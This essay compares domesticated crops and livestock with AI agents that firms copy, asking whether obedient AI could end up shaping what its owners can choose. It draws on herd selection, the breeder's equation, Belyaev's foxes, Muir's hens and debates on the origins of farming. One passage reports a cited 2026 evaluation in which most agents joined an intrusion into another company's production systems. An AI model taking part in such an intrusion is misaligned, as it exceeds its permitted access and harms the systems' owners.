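# The domestication analogy for obedient AI: who is selecting whom when owners choose which AI to copy

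## The comparison between domesticated species and copied AI

Domestication is the evolution of plants and animals that come to live with people and depend on them, though biologists dispute whether the definition should include human control. People multiplied wheat and cattle because they were useful, and firms now copy AI systems for much the same reason. Some scholars argue that crops and livestock also reshaped the societies that bred them. The domestication analogy raises the question of whether AI could do the same, even if it faithfully obeyed its owners. Owners might keep control over which systems they copy, or some systems might become so successful that owners have little choice but to copy them.

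### The scale of domesticated life

People and their animals make up an estimated 94 to 96 percent of the mammal weight on Earth, depending partly on which animals the researchers counted. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts people at 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock at 0.1 and wild mammals at 0.007. People and livestock therefore make up 96 percent of the total, which has no category for pets. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) uses whole body weight, including water, and estimates about 630 million tonnes of livestock, 390 million of people, a little over 20 million of dogs and cats, and some 60 million of wild mammals. Its wild mammal figure is higher than the 2018 one when both are in the same units. With pets included, the share for people and their animals is between 94 and 95 percent, which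 is probably why *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives 94 and Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives 95.

These totals include the people who breed the animals. In Our World in Data's breakdown, people make up 36 percent of mammal biomass, and livestock and pets make up 59 percent, with cattle alone at 38 percent.

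As recently as the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025). People and their domesticated mammals have since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The domestic gain is far larger than the wild loss, so livestock did not simply replace wild animals. People cleared land for their animals and used fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops to feed them.

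Chickens are the most numerous domesticated animals. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counted about 27 billion in 2023, more than three for every person. Poultry may make up 71 percent of the world's bird biomass. That figure is uncertain because the two estimates behind the wild-bird total differ widely, at 5 million and 24 million tonnes, but poultry outweigh wild birds under either estimate. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts the harvested area of the main crops at 1.5 billion hectares in 2024. Wheat covers roughly 220 million hectares, an area about the size of Greenland.

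### Selection in one herd

A dairy herd shows how such growth happens. Suppose a farmer has a hundred cows, of which twenty are calm at milking and eighty are nervous. This difference is variation, and if calm cows tend to have calm daughters, there is also inheritance. Because nervous cows kick, the farmer keeps twice as many daughters from each calm cow as from each nervous one.

Biologists define a variant's fitness as the average number of offspring, or copies, it leaves in the next round. Calm cows have twice the fitness of nervous cows on this farm, but they might not on another, because fitness depends on the surroundings as well as the animal. Fitness also doesn't measure merit or welfare, so a breed of hen can have very high fitness while each hen lives in misery.

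To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that daughters always take after their mothers and that each generation replaces the one before. Then the make-up of the herd follows one rule:

next ratio of calm to nervous = present ratio × (fitness of calm ÷ fitness of nervous)

The ratio of calm to nervous cows starts at 1:4. With a fitness ratio of 2, it doubles each generation, to 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and then 4:1, so after four generations 80 cows in 100 are calm. The size of the herd doesn't affect this ratio. If a farmer sold half of the calm calves and half of the nervous ones, the herd would be smaller but the ratio would be the same.

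A replicator is anything that people or nature copy and whose features affect how often they copy it. Inherited calmness in cattle qualifies, but a yellow ear tag doesn't, because calves don't inherit it.

The breeder is whoever decides which variants reproduce and by what standard. On this farm one person makes both decisions, but different people can make them. Suppose the dairy that buys the milk starts refusing any below a certain fat content. The farmer still picks the cows, but the standard now comes from the dairy, or perhaps from its customers, and a farmer who ignores it cannot sell milk. The selection criterion is whatever standard in fact determines which variants get copied, whether or not anyone has stated it.

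### A sales agent and its owner

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks such as answering enquiries or placing orders, and today it usually runs on a large language model. Copying an agent means copying its configuration, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the agent's instructions, tools, stored memory and settings. The owner is the person or organisation that runs the copies, pays for them and decides how many there are. The developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model and decides which versions to offer.

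Imagine a firm that sells office furniture and runs ten versions of a sales agent. All ten use the same model but differ in their instructions, the discounts they may offer and their stored records of past customers. Each handles a tenth of the enquiries for a month. One version sells more than the rest, so the firm deletes the other nine and makes a thousand copies of the winner. Next quarter it tries ten variations on that winner and repeats the process.

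Selection works on the AI versions as it does on the herd. The ten versions vary, the copies inherit whatever made the winner sell, and the firm is the breeder, choosing by sales. Selection is faster with AI, however. The farmer needed four generations to turn a minority of calm cows into a large majority, while the firm went from one version in ten to a thousand identical copies in a single round.

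Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe the same ingredients across the industry. Lines of AI models replicate through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Their model contrasts AI that serves people with "self-directed" AI that uses its resources to replicate itself. The furniture firm's agents are all of the first kind. They are obedient, or intent-aligned, meaning that each does what its owner intends and has no hidden aims.

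The assumption that AIs obey their owners is an idealisation. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Assuming such behaviour away narrows the problem to what selection does when no AI rebels. Fixing disobedience would not automatically fix any trouble that remains under this assumption.

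### Butler's letter of 1863

The comparison is much older than AI. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. He had got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution.

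In the letter, published in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He proposed that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. His example was the small watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In the domestication analogy, people are the breeders of machines and select them for usefulness.

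From this he concluded that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and that they would probably live better that way than in their present wild state. He also concluded that machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help produce their young.

Butler used livestock as evidence that machines would treat people kindly. He wrote that people treat their horses, cattle and sheep well on the whole, and that eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. The argument is weak even on its own terms, because fitness is different from welfare. A farmer who depends on hens has a reason to keep up their numbers, but that is not the same as a reason to treat any one of them well.

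Lo and Zhao, who open their paper with Butler's sentence about kindness, find a second gap in it. AI's dependence on people does not by itself ensure that it treats them well. If helping people requires some sacrifice from an AI lineage, but the resulting prosperity supports all AI lineages equally, the unhelpful ones benefit without making the sacrifice, and they spread. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful behaviour can win out if AI still needs people to restore it after a failure and people direct their support to the systems that helped them, for instance by restoring those first.

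Obedience affects the claim about kindness, because an obedient AI treats people however its owner intends, but it doesn't affect the claim about horses and dogs. Butler wrote that the breeding of machines would "remain always in our hands", and in the same letter that people were becoming more subservient to machines day by day. He qualified the first point a few lines later, allowing that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some. His evidence of subservience was the growing number of people who spent their working lives tending machines, not any disobedience by the machines. So Butler, writing at least half in jest, thought that people could control every act of copying and still become the domesticated party.

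### Two answers

Whether that combination is possible is the point on which the two main answers divide.

One view is that whoever controls the copying is simply the breeder. Suppose a firm tests ten versions of a sales agent and makes a thousand copies of the one it prefers. The agent can multiply only if the firm decides to copy it, so the copies reflect what the firm wanted, just as a calm herd reflects what the farmer wanted. If the firm changes its mind, it can switch the copies off. The firm even has an advantage over the farmer, because a farmer who regrets breeding out a trait may never get it back, whereas the firm can run the nine rejected versions again if it saved them.

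The other answer is that the success of the copies limits, and eventually determines, what the breeder can choose. Suppose the furniture firm's rivals adopt similar agents. Prices fall, customers get used to answers within seconds, and the firm lets its human sales staff go. Two years later, a manager would prefer a version that takes longer over each enquiry and tells people when they do not need a new desk. She is free to choose it, but it sells less, and at the new prices the firm cannot cover its costs with it. Either she returns to the old version or the firm closes and her preferred configuration disappears with it. The firms still trading are those that copied the stronger seller. A person made each copying decision, but the criterion has become whatever keeps a firm in business rather than what any manager wants, much as the dairy's fat requirement replaced the farmer's own taste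 in cows.

Every agent in this story did exactly what its owner intended, and that was a large part of why owners made so many copies. A firm that could not trust its agents would run fewer of them, keep more staff, and find it easier to change course. Obedience can therefore speed up the process.

No agent aimed to be copied, either. The rule for the herd contains a ratio of fitnesses and no term for what a cow wants. It would work equally well for wheat, which wants nothing, though some writers still say that wheat domesticated people. Lo and Zhao likewise argue that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more replication can become more common without intending to reproduce.

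Population figures cannot settle which of the two answers is right. A population of twenty-seven billion chickens is consistent both with people freely preferring chicken and with farmers having no other way to stay solvent. Cases in which breeders come to want something different are more informative. The answer then depends on how much a change costs, who bears that cost, and whether breeders acting together can do what one of them alone cannot. The furniture firm may be unable to change on its own even though the whole trade, or a government, could. In that case, people are in charge as a group but not individually.

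Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, servitude had already begun. This test of servitude is too blunt because it doesn't distinguish being unable to give something up from being unable to choose among its varieties. People could not give up cereals without mass starvation, but they can still change which cereals they sow. Likewise, an economy might be unable to do without AI agents and still have a wide choice among them. The second answer needs the stronger claim that people lose this choice too.

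## How breeders shape a population, with and without intending to

If a farmer keeps the daughters of her calm cows, the herd grows calmer, whether she wants a calmer breed or just wants to be kicked less. Charles Darwin called it methodical selection when breeders work towards a goal they have in mind, and unconscious selection when people's choices cause lasting change that nobody aimed at. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), he wrote that people who keep the animals they prize and destroy the worthless ones bring about great changes "without any intention or thought of improving the breed".

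In both intentional and unintentional selection, someone chooses to let some individuals breed at the expense of others. The only difference, according to Del Savio and Mameli's *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (2020), is whether that person means to change later generations.

Deliberate selection doesn't always change a population lastingly. Darwin's one example of methodical selection among people was Frederick William I of Prussia, who forced tall men into his guard regiment and tall women to marry them. Many tall men reportedly grew up in the villages where the grenadiers lived. But the scheme was small and short-lived, and it left no lasting mark on the population, while farmers who never thought about heredity have changed their animals far more.

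### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict how far a trait will move in one generation with a short formula:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the animals that become parents and the average of the whole herd. R is the response, the gap between their offspring's average and the old herd average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on, and it lies between 0 and 1. The square in the symbol is historical, and the value goes into the formula as it stands.

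If a herd averages 8,000 kg of milk per cow per year and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 9,000 kg, the selection differential, S, is 1,000 kg. If the heritability is 0.3, the response to selection is R = 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 kg, and the next generation averages 8,300 kg.

The other 700 kg disappears because the best milkers were partly lucky. A cow that gives 9,000 kg probably passes on better genes for milk than most of the herd, but she probably also had good feed, good health and an easy calving that year, which her daughters don't inherit.

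The example treats both parents as equally good. Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge them by their daughters and other relatives. A farmer who chose her cows carefully but used average bulls would have a selection differential of only 500 kg, averaged over the two parents, and would gain 150 kg.

At 300 kg a generation, ten generations would add 3,000 kg if the farmer stayed equally strict and heritability didn't fall. But heritability may fall, because selection tends to use up the inherited differences it acts on.

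In the formula, S depends only on which animals bred, not on what the farmer intended. If the same cows breed, S is 1,000 kg whether she studied the milk records with a target in view or sold her poorest milkers because she needed the cash, and their daughters' expected yield is the same. Methodical selection can still achieve more over time, because a breeder with a goal measures more carefully and keeps choosing in the same direction for longer.

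### Traits that come along with the chosen one

When breeders select for one trait, they usually also change traits they didn't select, because animals inherit them together. Geneticists call this a correlated response. It can happen because one gene affects several traits (pleiotropy), or because genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together (linkage).

A second formula gives the size of the effect:

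correlated response = b × R

Here b is the change in the second trait that goes with one unit of inherited change in the first. Suppose that in the milk herd, genes that add 100 kg of milk also add 2 kg of body weight on average. Then b is 0.02, and the 300 kg gain in milk comes with a 6 kg gain in body weight, even though nobody weighed the cows. When b is negative, the second trait declines as the first increases, as fertility did in dairy cattle bred for milk.

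The breeder fully controls which cows reproduce, yet she still gets a trait she didn't choose. She may not find out for years unless someone is measuring that trait.

Traits are bundled even more tightly in AI. A calf gets half its genes from each parent, and the shuffling slowly separates traits whose genes merely sit near each other. Copying an AI's configuration shuffles nothing, so when the furniture firm made a thousand copies of its best sales agent, it copied every feature, including those that had nothing to do with sales.

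### Belyaev's foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to produce correlated responses. He had noticed that many domestic mammals share features that their wild relatives lack, such as floppy ears, curled tails, white patches and a breeding season that lasts more than a few weeks. He suspected that selection for tameness had produced all of these features. The genes that govern fear act through hormones and brain chemistry, which also affect how the rest of the body grows.

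In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in Novosibirsk, starting with 30 males and 100 vixens. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after he died in 1985. In *Early Canid Domestication*, Trut (1999) writes that the team selected only for tameness. Every month from the age of one month to six or seven, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At sexual maturity, the team graded the foxes on a scale from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined for company. In the later years, the team typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept contact with people short, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

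By the sixth generation some pups were so friendly that the team added a higher grade, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. They made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 percent by the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes.

The speed is roughly what the breeder's equation predicts. Trut's group estimated that about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to the experimenter was genetic, a little above the heritability in the milk example. With so few animals breeding, the selection differential was also very large.

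Belyaev's correlated responses also seemed to appear. White patches emerged in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. Shorter tails and legs came after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits stayed rare, found in anywhere from a few foxes in 10,000 to a few in 100. The tame pups also began to show fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in ordinary foxes, and their stress hormones rose later too.

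The experiment's foxes were not wild to begin with, though writers often say it turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations. Trut herself had said that most came from a fur farm in Estonia and were tamer than wild foxes from the start. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them further back, to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where the first fox farm opened in 1887. A promoter of the fur trade shipped 65 pairs from the island to Russia in 1928. Geneticists examined maternally inherited DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all of it matched Canadian foxes.

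The islanders had already achieved much of what the experiment was later credited with. They deliberately bred foxes for white markings. A photograph from 1922 shows a breeder with a fox resting in his arms, and some of the island's adult foxes had floppy ears. Lord and colleagues found no record of islanders selecting for friendliness, though experts at the time knew that docile foxes bred better. If so, the island's tame foxes are a good example of unconscious selection, because farmers who wanted more pelts filled their pens with the offspring of whichever foxes would breed.

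Lord and colleagues count a trait as a by-product of tameness only if it appears or rises sharply when selection begins, is more common in the selected line than in the unselected one, and occurs more often in the tamer individuals within the selected line. No trait from the fox experiment passes all three tests. White patches occurred in 12 percent of selected foxes and 1 percent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 percent and 1 percent. These gaps are large, but both populations descend from few animals, and in small populations a trait can become common by chance. Ears that were slow to stand up were about equally rare in both, at 0.23 and 0.17 percent. Nobody had shown that patches or curled tails were more common in the tamest foxes.

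A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some points about the foxes' origins but objects that the three tests are too strict and rule out features that nearly all domestic animals share.

Selection for tameness worked, and nobody in this exchange doubts it. The evidence that it also changed the foxes' ears and coats is weak. The change in the timing of fear and stress hormones is better evidence of a correlated response, but it is so closely related to tameness that it may be part of the same trait. The foxes' history also shows how much a breeder can depend on earlier breeders. Belyaev could change the population quickly because the foxes he got from fur farmers already tolerated cages and varied in friendliness.

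The same institute made much less progress with river otters, for which nobody had done that work. Trut reports that only eight of the 50 wild otters the institute caught contributed offspring to the next generation, and that the project later stopped. Captivity had removed most of the otters from the breeding population before any experimenter could choose among them.

### Muir's hens

A careful breeder can miss her target through correlated responses, or by measuring the right trait in the wrong unit.

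Egg farms have often kept several hens to a cage, where they peck and sometimes kill each other. Breeding from the best individual layers is risky in these conditions, because a hen may lay well at the expense of the others. Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of ten lays 20 extra eggs a year by keeping the rest from the feed, and each of the other nine lays 5 fewer. The others lose 45 eggs between them, so the cage produces 25 fewer overall, but a breeder who compares the egg counts of individual hens will still pick her. If the breeder then fills a cage with ten hens like her, each gains 20 eggs from her own aggression and loses 45 to the aggression of the other nine, so each lays 25 fewer than a peaceful hen would among other peaceful hens.

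The simple form of the breeder's equation doesn't account for this because it includes only a hen's own genes and luck, although her cage mates' genes also affect how much she lays.

Starting in 1982, the animal geneticist William Muir tested a remedy in a line of White Leghorns. He housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). A family whose hens laid well by pecking their cagemates to death would do badly as a group. For comparison, he kept an unselected line with one bird to a cage.

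| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2, or earliest reported | Generation 6, or latest reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The unselected hens, which lived alone with no other hens to peck them, died at a rate of 9.1 percent. After a few generations of selection, hens in shared cages survived about as well. Most of the improvement came by the third generation, and Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim such birds' beaks.

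Egg production rose from 91 eggs to 237, mostly because hens lived longer. Survival roughly doubled, from 169 days to 348, while the daily rate of laying rose by about 30 percent. Together, these two changes account for nearly all of the increase.

Muir compared his line with its own earlier generations and with unselected birds, but he did not breed a line from the best individual layers for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that selecting whole families works very well, but not how badly selecting individual birds would have done in the same cages.

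A breeder who switches from selecting individual hens to selecting whole cages still wants eggs and has no more control over which birds breed than before. But selecting the hen that lays the most in her cage can reward her for harming her cagemates, a reward that disappears when the breeder selects the cage that lays the most. The furniture firm would face the same problem if one version of its sales agent raised its own sales by offering discounts that drew customers away from the other nine.

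### Weeds that farmers bred by pulling them up

Darwin's unconscious selection at least favours what people like. Farmers have also bred plants that they were trying to get rid of.

Some weeds escape removal by looking like the crop around them, which botanists call crop mimicry. Suppose a farmer weeding a wheat field by hand pulls up 90% of the weeds that look nothing like wheat, but only half of those that resemble it. Then 50% of the wheat-like weeds survive, compared with 10% of the others, so they have five times the fitness. If they start at 1 for every 100 of the others, there are 5 for every 100 after one season, 25 after two and 125 after three. Sieving the harvest also selects for seed size, because weed seeds that match the grain in size stay in the seed store, and the farmer sows them herself the following year.

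A farmer weeding a wheat field tries to remove everything that isn't wheat, but the weeds she fails to notice survive and reproduce. She therefore unintentionally selects for weeds that look like wheat, and the better she weeds, the faster they come to resemble it.

Some of these weeds became crops. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that rye and oats probably began as weeds in cereal fields. They argue that such weeds adapted to cultivation in essentially the same way as the crops did. Lord and colleagues note that farmers grow rye as a major crop, while weed scientists still list it as a noxious weed.

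Hunting works similarly. Trophy hunters remove the largest animals, and the remaining populations can evolve smaller bodies and earlier maturity, the opposite of what hunters want. The National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) calls this "unnatural selection".

With other species, people did not choose which individuals bred. House mice, for example, adapted to permanent settlements on their own. The yeasts in bread and beer are an even clearer case, as Del Savio and Mameli observe, because for thousands of years nobody knew that yeasts existed. Strains that worked better in dough or beer still spread. Cats seem largely to have selected themselves, as wildcats that tolerated living near people fed on the rodents and refuse around early farming villages.

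### Did the first farmers know what they were doing?

Researchers disagree about how much of this describes the origin of the main crops and livestock. Some think that people domesticated plants knowingly and quickly, while others think that the process was slow and unplanned. Spengler and colleagues hold the second view and say that opinion has shifted toward it since about 2009.

In *Plant domestication in the Neolithic Near East* (2020), the plant scientist Shahal Abbo and the archaeologist Avi Gopher argue that people domesticated plants deliberately. They reject the idea that people and plants slid into a mutually useful relationship, and they doubt that cultivating wild plants was a necessary stage on the way to crops. They take the biological peculiarities of the first Near Eastern crops as evidence that growers knew their plants and acted on that knowledge. They connect this with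 a change in how Neolithic people saw their relation to the natural world.

Melinda Zeder, also an archaeologist, takes a position between the two. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, describes domestication as a mutualism, in which both species benefit and evolve together. People sustain it by taking a large part in the other species' care and reproduction to secure a steady supply of something they want. The plants or animals do better than their relatives outside the mutualism. People's goals matter in this account, and Zeder (2017), in *Domestication as a model system for the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, criticises earlier theories in which goal-directed human behaviour "plays little if any role".

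Robert Spengler, who led the 2025 paper on definitions, thinks nobody selected the early crop traits on purpose. In an interview for Eat This Podcast's *A Fresh Look at Domestication* (2025), he says people have consciously bred plants and animals only in the last few hundred years. Before that, he says, people had no concept of changing a species over time, although they worked hard and knowingly to get more out of their fields.

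That last point removes part of the disagreement, because wanting a reliable harvest is not the same as wanting a different kind of wheat. Zeder's argument requires only the first intention, which Spengler doesn't deny. Abbo and Gopher claim the second as well, so theirs is the position that evidence about the pace of change could weaken.

The best-studied change is in how cereals drop their seeds. In wild wheat and barley, the small stems that hold the grains shatter when ripe, scattering the seeds up to two metres from the plant. In the domestic forms, these stems are tough, and the grain stays on the ear until someone threshes it. The traditional explanation was that when people cut whole stalks with sickles, they lost the grain that shattered, so more and more of the seed they took home and sowed came from plants with tough stems.

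Spengler objects that many peoples who gather wild grain beat it into a basket or swing a basket through the ripe heads, which works only if the stems are brittle. He adds that the sickle seems to have come too late. Maeda, working with Dorian Fuller of University College London, counted sickle blades from sites in the Fertile Crescent and found that the blades became common only after tough stems had become the norm. Spengler infers that people took up the sickle to cope with a change they hadn't wanted. He says the change took thousands of years and was too slow for anyone to notice within a generation.

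The ratio rule from the dairy herd shows how a slow change can suggest that growers did not intend it. Suppose tough plants start at 1 for every 1,000 brittle ones and end at 1,000 for every brittle one, a millionfold change in the ratio. If growers had sown twice as many seeds from each tough plant as from each brittle plant, the ratio would have doubled every year and reached that level in about 20 harvests. If it took 2,000 years instead, the tough plants' average advantage was only about 0.7 percent a year. A grower who recognised tough ears and wanted them is unlikely to have favoured them so weakly.

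This doesn't completely rule out deliberate selection. Growers who topped up their seed from wild stands after a bad year would have set the ratio back each time, so selection could have been stronger than the slow average suggests. The calculation also covers only cereals, while the first Near Eastern crops included lentils and chickpeas. Spengler and colleagues concede that researchers have made a strong case for slow change in the early cereals, but not in every crop. Many long-lived plants, such as fruit trees, probably changed through a single crossing of two species, which can happen quickly.

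Larger grain feeds people better, but an analysis of ancient grain measurements cited by Lord and colleagues found no link between the increase in grain size and selection for yield. Competition between seedlings explains the increase better. A larger seed gives its seedling more food, so in a densely sown field the seedling comes up faster and shades its neighbours. In the wild, large seeds are at a disadvantage because they are harder to spread. Spengler points out that farming removed this disadvantage, since a person can sow a seed of any size. On this account, farmers made grain larger by creating conditions that favoured large seeds, without ever choosing seeds for their size.

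He explains the tough stem in a similar way. People protected the plants from grazing animals, the plants and their seeds grew larger, and the thicker stems stopped shattering. If he is right, the most famous crop trait was a correlated response. This explanation is plausible but more speculative than the timing of the sickles.

An animal's present use reveals little about how its domestication began. Nearly everyone who keeps chickens today keeps them for food, but wild junglefowl first came to live near people because dry rice farming attracted them, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Larson (2014) models how animals could become domestic without deliberate selection. The model builds on Zeder's three routes: some animals came for scraps, some were prey that hunters began to manage, and people sought out others, such as horses and donkeys, for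 their labour. People started with a clear purpose for the living animal only on the last route.

On this evidence, most of the early changes in cereals and in several animals were probably unplanned, while deliberate breeding explains much of how farmers have changed them since. The case that people domesticated a crop knowingly is strongest where a grower who didn't understand the crop's biology would have failed, and it has to be made separately for each crop.

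### What the word implies about control

The disagreement over the history of domestication is also about what the word means. Spengler and colleagues collected about fifty published definitions and identified nine conditions that some include and others leave out. Among them are requirements that the change benefit people, that it come from intentional breeding, that people own the organism, and that one species control the other.

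In 2022, two biologists disagreed about whether domestication requires control. Michael Purugganan defined domestication as a mutualism in which one species protects, supplies and controls another and then feeds on it or takes resources from it. His definition covers ants that farm fungi. Charles Clement replied that control isn't necessary, and Purugganan answered that control is what sets domestication apart.

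Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people have made, and they call a population domestic once it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. They don't require human control, because between 76 and 83 percent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. They also object to requiring mutualism, because it is hard to show that both species gain overall. Farming, for example, gave people more food but also worse teeth and new diseases.

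Spengler and colleagues propose a wider definition, which covers any heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with people. A 2025 scientific opinion on fur animals, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, favours a narrower definition that refers to "a life under human supervision".

Some familiar animals change status depending on which standard one applies.

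| | People choose which individuals breed (Darwin) | Cannot persist outside a human-made environment (Lord and others) | Inherited change through contact with people (Spengler and others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Domestic | Not domestic | Domestic |
| Fur-farm fox | Domestic | Not domestic | Domestic |
| House mouse | Not domestic | Domestic | Domestic |
| Bed bug | Not domestic | Probably domestic | Domestic |

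Horses fail the middle test because herds do well without people. Fur-farm foxes also fail it, because those that escape can thrive in the wild. Bed bugs probably pass, because biologists find them only in buildings. Yet people control caged foxes far more than they control bed bugs, which nobody is in charge of in any useful sense.

Whether a crop could domesticate people depends on the definition of domestication. Lord and colleagues rule it out because they apply the term only to nonhuman populations. Spengler and colleagues allow that people may count as domesticated. Asked who domesticated whom, Spengler answers that neither side did, because domestication happened through evolution, which neither the plant nor the farmer was steering.

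Copied AI would easily fit several of these definitions. Owners choose which configurations to copy, as Darwin's standard requires, and every configuration needs computers and electricity that people supply, which resembles the standard of Lord and colleagues. But people also chose which plants to remove when they weeded the wheat field, and bed bugs also depend on buildings that people supply. Calling AI domesticated therefore leaves open whether its owners control the direction of selection.

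## How crops and livestock changed the people who bred them

Writers who say that wheat domesticated people usually combine three claims: that domesticated species multiplied, that they changed human bodies and societies, and that their success came to determine what people could choose. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a crop could spread over half the world without changing its growers much, or damage their teeth and still leave them free to plant something else. Only the claim about choice would mean that breeders lost control of selection.

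### The plant's point of view

The archaeologist David Rindos turned the idea into a scholarly theory in 1984. Yee (1994), in a review titled *The Origins of Agriculture* after Rindos's book, explains that Rindos wanted to weaken the "paradigm of consciousness", the insistence that farming began because people deliberately changed what they did. Rindos described agriculture as "a type of animal-plant relationship", in a passage quoted in Salon's *Did humans domesticate plants, or did they domesticate us?* On his account, plants that did well around people became more common, people came to rely on them, and each side kept changing in response to the other. Biologists call this process coevolution, and neither side has to plan it.

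The journalist Michael Pollan brought the argument to a much wider readership. According to a teachers' guide from Penguin Random House, he was planting potatoes near an apple tree full of bees when he wondered how a gardener's role differed from a bumblebee's. The bee spreads the tree's pollen as it collects nectar, and the gardener likewise spreads the potato's genes by growing it to eat. Dr Pat Reads' *The Botany of Desire by Michael Pollan* (2015) reproduces his conclusion that domestication is just as much "something certain plants and animals have done to us". Pollan (2001) adds in *The Botany of Desire* that people overrate their power over other species. Nobody has managed to domesticate the oak, whose nutritious acorns are too bitter to eat, but the apple spread across America with settlers who carried its seed.

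The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the strongest claim in *Sapiens*, where, as Salon reports it, he concludes that plants such as wheat "domesticated Homo sapiens, rather than vice versa". Ten thousand years ago wheat was one wild grass among many, and within a few millennia it grew all over the world. Meanwhile, he argues, the average farmer worked harder than the average forager and ate worse, because the extra food went into population growth and pampered elites.

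Robert Spengler doubts that anyone selected the early crop traits on purpose, and his recent book is subtitled *how plants evolved to exploit humanity* (Eat This Podcast interview page). In an earlier paper, he describes how the traits could have evolved without deliberate selection. Many ancestors of today's crops relied on large animals to spread their seeds, and spread less well after those animals died out. The early crop traits then gave plants an advantage because people spread the seeds instead.

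Wheat has no aims and cannot exploit anyone. Pollan writes of bees and apple trees that "Consciousness needn't enter into it on either side" (quoted in Farnam Street's *Coevolution and Artificial Selection*). Some archaeologists disagree. In *Reconsidering domestication from a process archaeology perspective*, Bogaard, Allaby and colleagues (2021) argue that all organisms are agents with goals, and that the view of domestication as human mastery dates from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe. But even if growing towards the light counts as a goal, wheat has no goals that concern people.

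The argument doesn't require wheat to have aims, because selection works without them, but it supports a weaker conclusion than its language suggests. Bees and apple trees also changed each other, and nobody concludes from this that the trees control the bees. Words like "exploit" also imply that people ended up worse off and could not give up farming. Determining whether that happened requires evidence from human history, not just evidence of wheat's success.

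### More sheep, fewer kinds of sheep

Domesticated species have multiplied. There are about 1.2 billion sheep (Fuks and Marom, 2021, *Sheep and wheat domestication in southwest Asia*), and domesticated wheat covers more land than any other crop, even though it depends on people to plant it.

A species can thrive while losing diversity. Sheep breeders now use artificial insemination, which lets a few rams father very large numbers of lambs. Many breeds have an effective population size below 50, so they lose genetic diversity as fast as a flock of fewer than 50 animals mating at random. Some kinds of wheat have disappeared entirely. Farmers in Anatolia and the Balkans grew one, which archaeologists call new glume wheat, for millennia before it died out. Bread wheat now makes up almost 95 percent of the world's wheat harvest.

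The size of a breed's population also doesn't measure how well its animals live. A breed can keep growing in number even if its hens die as fast as Muir's early caged hens did, as long as farmers hatch enough replacements.

### The returns from an hour's work

The spread of farming needs explaining because farming does not seem to have made food easier to get. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles estimated how many calories people obtain per hour of work, including the time they spend processing food and replacing what rots in storage. He used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers who had only hand tools. Cereals returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour, and wild foods returned 1,662.

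Farming therefore returned about 63 percent as much as foraging, or 58 percent after Bowles adjusts for risk and delay. A farmer who depends on two crops can lose most of a year's food to one drought, while a forager who eats many species can turn to others when one fails. The farmer also has to wait months after sowing before the crop can be eaten.

These figures are rough, because the foraging returns come from few societies and vary widely between them. But Bowles argues that most of the likely errors make early farming look more productive, relative to foraging, than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and better crops. About 76 percent of a modern einkorn wheat harvest is edible, for example, compared with 46 percent of a wild one. Recent foragers, meanwhile, mostly live on poor land because farmers took the rest. The main error in the other direction is that the first farmers may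 have had more land each, so he raised the farming returns by about 8 percent.

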